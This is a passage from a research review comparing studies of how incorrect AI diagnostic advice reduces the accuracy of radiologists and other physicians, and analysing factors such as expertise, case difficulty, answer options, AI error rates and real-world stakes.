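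Bernstein and colleagues' result is the best one to compare with the 2025 Michigan experiment. Both teams scored each answer as yes or no, although the Michigan clinicians gave ratings from 0 to 100, which the researchers split at 50. In both studies, readers were about 64% accurate without AI on the cases where the AI was wrong, and most of the AI output they saw was correct. Yet the radiologists lost two and a half to three times as many percentage points of accuracy as the Michigan clinicians. This is the strongest evidence in the table that imaging readers lose more, but it comes from only five people and 12 images.

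The 2023 Michigan trial may not show even that difference. If its 11.3-point drop in accuracy is an average across one biased diagnosis and two unbiased ones, physicians lost roughly 34 points on the biased diagnosis, about as much as the radiologists did.

The fairest way to compare how much accuracy differs between correct and wrong advice is within a single experiment. Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists, internists and emergency physicians the same X-rays and the same advice, and scored them the same way. The gap was 40 points for the radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. On that evidence, imaging specialists and acute-care physicians don't differ enough in this gap to need explaining, although the radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad.

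Michigan's 33-point gap needs adjusting for case difficulty before it can be compared fairly with the gaps among Gaube and colleagues' physicians. Difficulty accounted for 17 of the 33 points, whereas random assignment of the wrong advice had already removed differences in difficulty from the other gaps. Without those 17 points, the Michigan gap is 16, less than half the size of the others. Part of the remaining difference may come from the 2021 study's scoring, which counted any agreement with the advice as right when the advice was correct and as wrong when it was not.

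The Lahore result cannot be fairly compared with the imaging results because it averages flawed and unaltered cases together. The rough estimate for the flawed cases alone, 29 to 37 points, is close to the other gaps in the table.

### Evidence beyond the image

The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study may have lost more accuracy than hospital physicians because they had less information to check the AI against. A hospital physician who doubts an AI's pneumonia score can look at the white cell count, the temperature and the history. The radiologists had no history and only one frontal X-ray per patient to weigh against an AI result of "Abnormal".

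Agarwal and colleagues provide the only randomised evidence on whether clinical information changes how AI predictions affect radiologists. They gave radiologists the clinical history, vital signs and laboratory results for some patients and withheld them for others. This information brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference. It did not detectably change the effect of showing the AI's predictions, but the analysis pooled all predictions. The information might still protect radiologists against the few that are badly wrong, which could be tested by analysing those predictions separately.

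Other results suggest that history is not a complete explanation. Gaube and colleagues supplied a short clinical history with every X-ray and still found gaps of about 40 points. The Spanish physicians, who could ask the simulated patient anything, lost 18 points. Extra evidence helps only if it contradicts the AI's advice and the physician notices the contradiction.

### Answer options and unaided accuracy

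The more possible answers a case has, the less fully lost accuracy reflects reliance on wrong AI advice. With two options, everyone who doesn't follow the wrong answer is right, so each additional person who follows it lowers accuracy. With 14 options, a physician can switch from another wrong diagnosis to the AI's without changing accuracy.

Someone guessing between two answers is right half the time, and someone guessing among seven is right 14% of the time. Accuracy well below the guessing rate therefore suggests that advice has pushed people towards the wrong answer. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists' accuracy fell to between 32% and 39% on yes-or-no questions. The Michigan clinicians' accuracy fell to 53%, close to a coin toss.

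None of the studies in the table varied the number of options while keeping the cases the same. The number of options is unlikely to explain why Bernstein and colleagues' result differs from Michigan's, since both teams reduced each answer to two categories. It may help explain why the experiment with example X-rays found no loss.

Low unaided accuracy is another likely reason for that null result. If a wrong AI wins over a fixed share of the people who would have been right, then

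same-case loss = share won over × unaided accuracy

The Michigan clinicians lost 10 of their 63 percentage points of accuracy, or 16%. The same proportional loss from an unaided accuracy of 24% would be only 4 points, far too small for the experiment with example X-rays to detect.

If unaided accuracy explained most of the variation, the share of correct answers lost would be similar everywhere. It isn't.

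| Study | AI outputs that were wrong | Unaided accuracy on them | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Dokkyo list trial | 50% | 39% | 21% |
| Hou and colleagues | 33% | 39% | 23% |
| Dermatology multiple-choice test | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 13% | 65% | 39% to 51% |
| Spanish simulated consultations | 36% | 30% | 60% |

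The losses differ by a factor of about four between these studies, whether measured in percentage points or as a share of unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy still matters for interpreting each individual result.

### How often the AI was wrong

People who rarely notice an AI's mistakes might check it less. Two of the studies with the fewest wrong outputs, at 13%, had fairly large losses, which is consistent with this explanation. The Spanish consultations are not consistent with it, because physicians lost the largest share of their correct answers there even though more than a third of the suggestions were wrong.

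Errors were rarest in the lung pathology trial, at 2.3%. Its pathologists abandoned at least 12 of the 39 or fewer diagnoses they had got right alone, or at least about 31%. That is a higher share than in Michigan, but the two are not quite comparable because the Michigan figure is a net loss, which subtracts any answers that clinicians corrected.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the AI's error rate, because the studies also differ in other ways, including what participants were told about the AI. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that each program had an AUROC above 0.85. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten mammograms on which every suggestion was correct, to build the system's credibility. Either step could increase trust regardless of the later error rate. A proper test would show all participants the same wrong outputs and randomly vary how many correct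 ones each participant also saw.

### Expertise

Within single studies, less experienced readers usually lose more accuracy. In the aneurysm study, the share of false alarms that readers called unremarkable fell by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 13 among moderately experienced ones, and did not change among the very experienced. Each group apparently had only three readers, so one unusually trusting person could have produced much of the 40-point drop. Dratsch and colleagues found the same order among mammogram readers, and in the X-ray feedback study, students lost more than the average participant.

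Yu and colleagues had many more readers and found no such pattern. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, past use of AI tools and unaided skill all failed to predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from the AI. When they measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, because those who had done badly by luck tended to improve the second time. The link disappeared when they used separate X-rays for the two measurements.

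Martin, using all 227 radiologists, found that less accurate ones gained more from the AI when he compared radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. But both Martin and Yu and colleagues measured the AI's overall effect, which came mostly from good predictions. A novice could gain more than an expert from good predictions and also lose more from bad ones, and these differences would partly cancel out in the overall effect.

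Expertise can't explain why Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists lost more accuracy than the Michigan clinicians. If skill in reading X-rays protects against wrong advice, the radiologists should have lost less. They had 1 to 14 years of experience and rarely missed any of the four cancers when reading without AI.

### Answers without real consequences

Every participant in the table's main comparisons knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. This might have made them careless, in which case practice would be safer than the experiments suggest. Agarwal and colleagues tested part of this idea by offering some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the results. Their participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for patient care.

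That is good evidence that the participants took the reading seriously, but weaker evidence about how they responded to wrong advice, because the bonus analysis did not look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

Real consequences could also make physicians rely more on wrong AI advice. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists recommended more unneeded scans when they believed the AI's result would be kept on file rather than deleted (86.0% against 80.5%, P = 0.03). Misses were also more common, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a record of disagreement could later come up in court. These radiologists could not have been sued, so the pressure may be stronger in a hospital.

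However, professional readers do not always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that after a wrong first reading of a mammogram, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if the first reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI produced more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.
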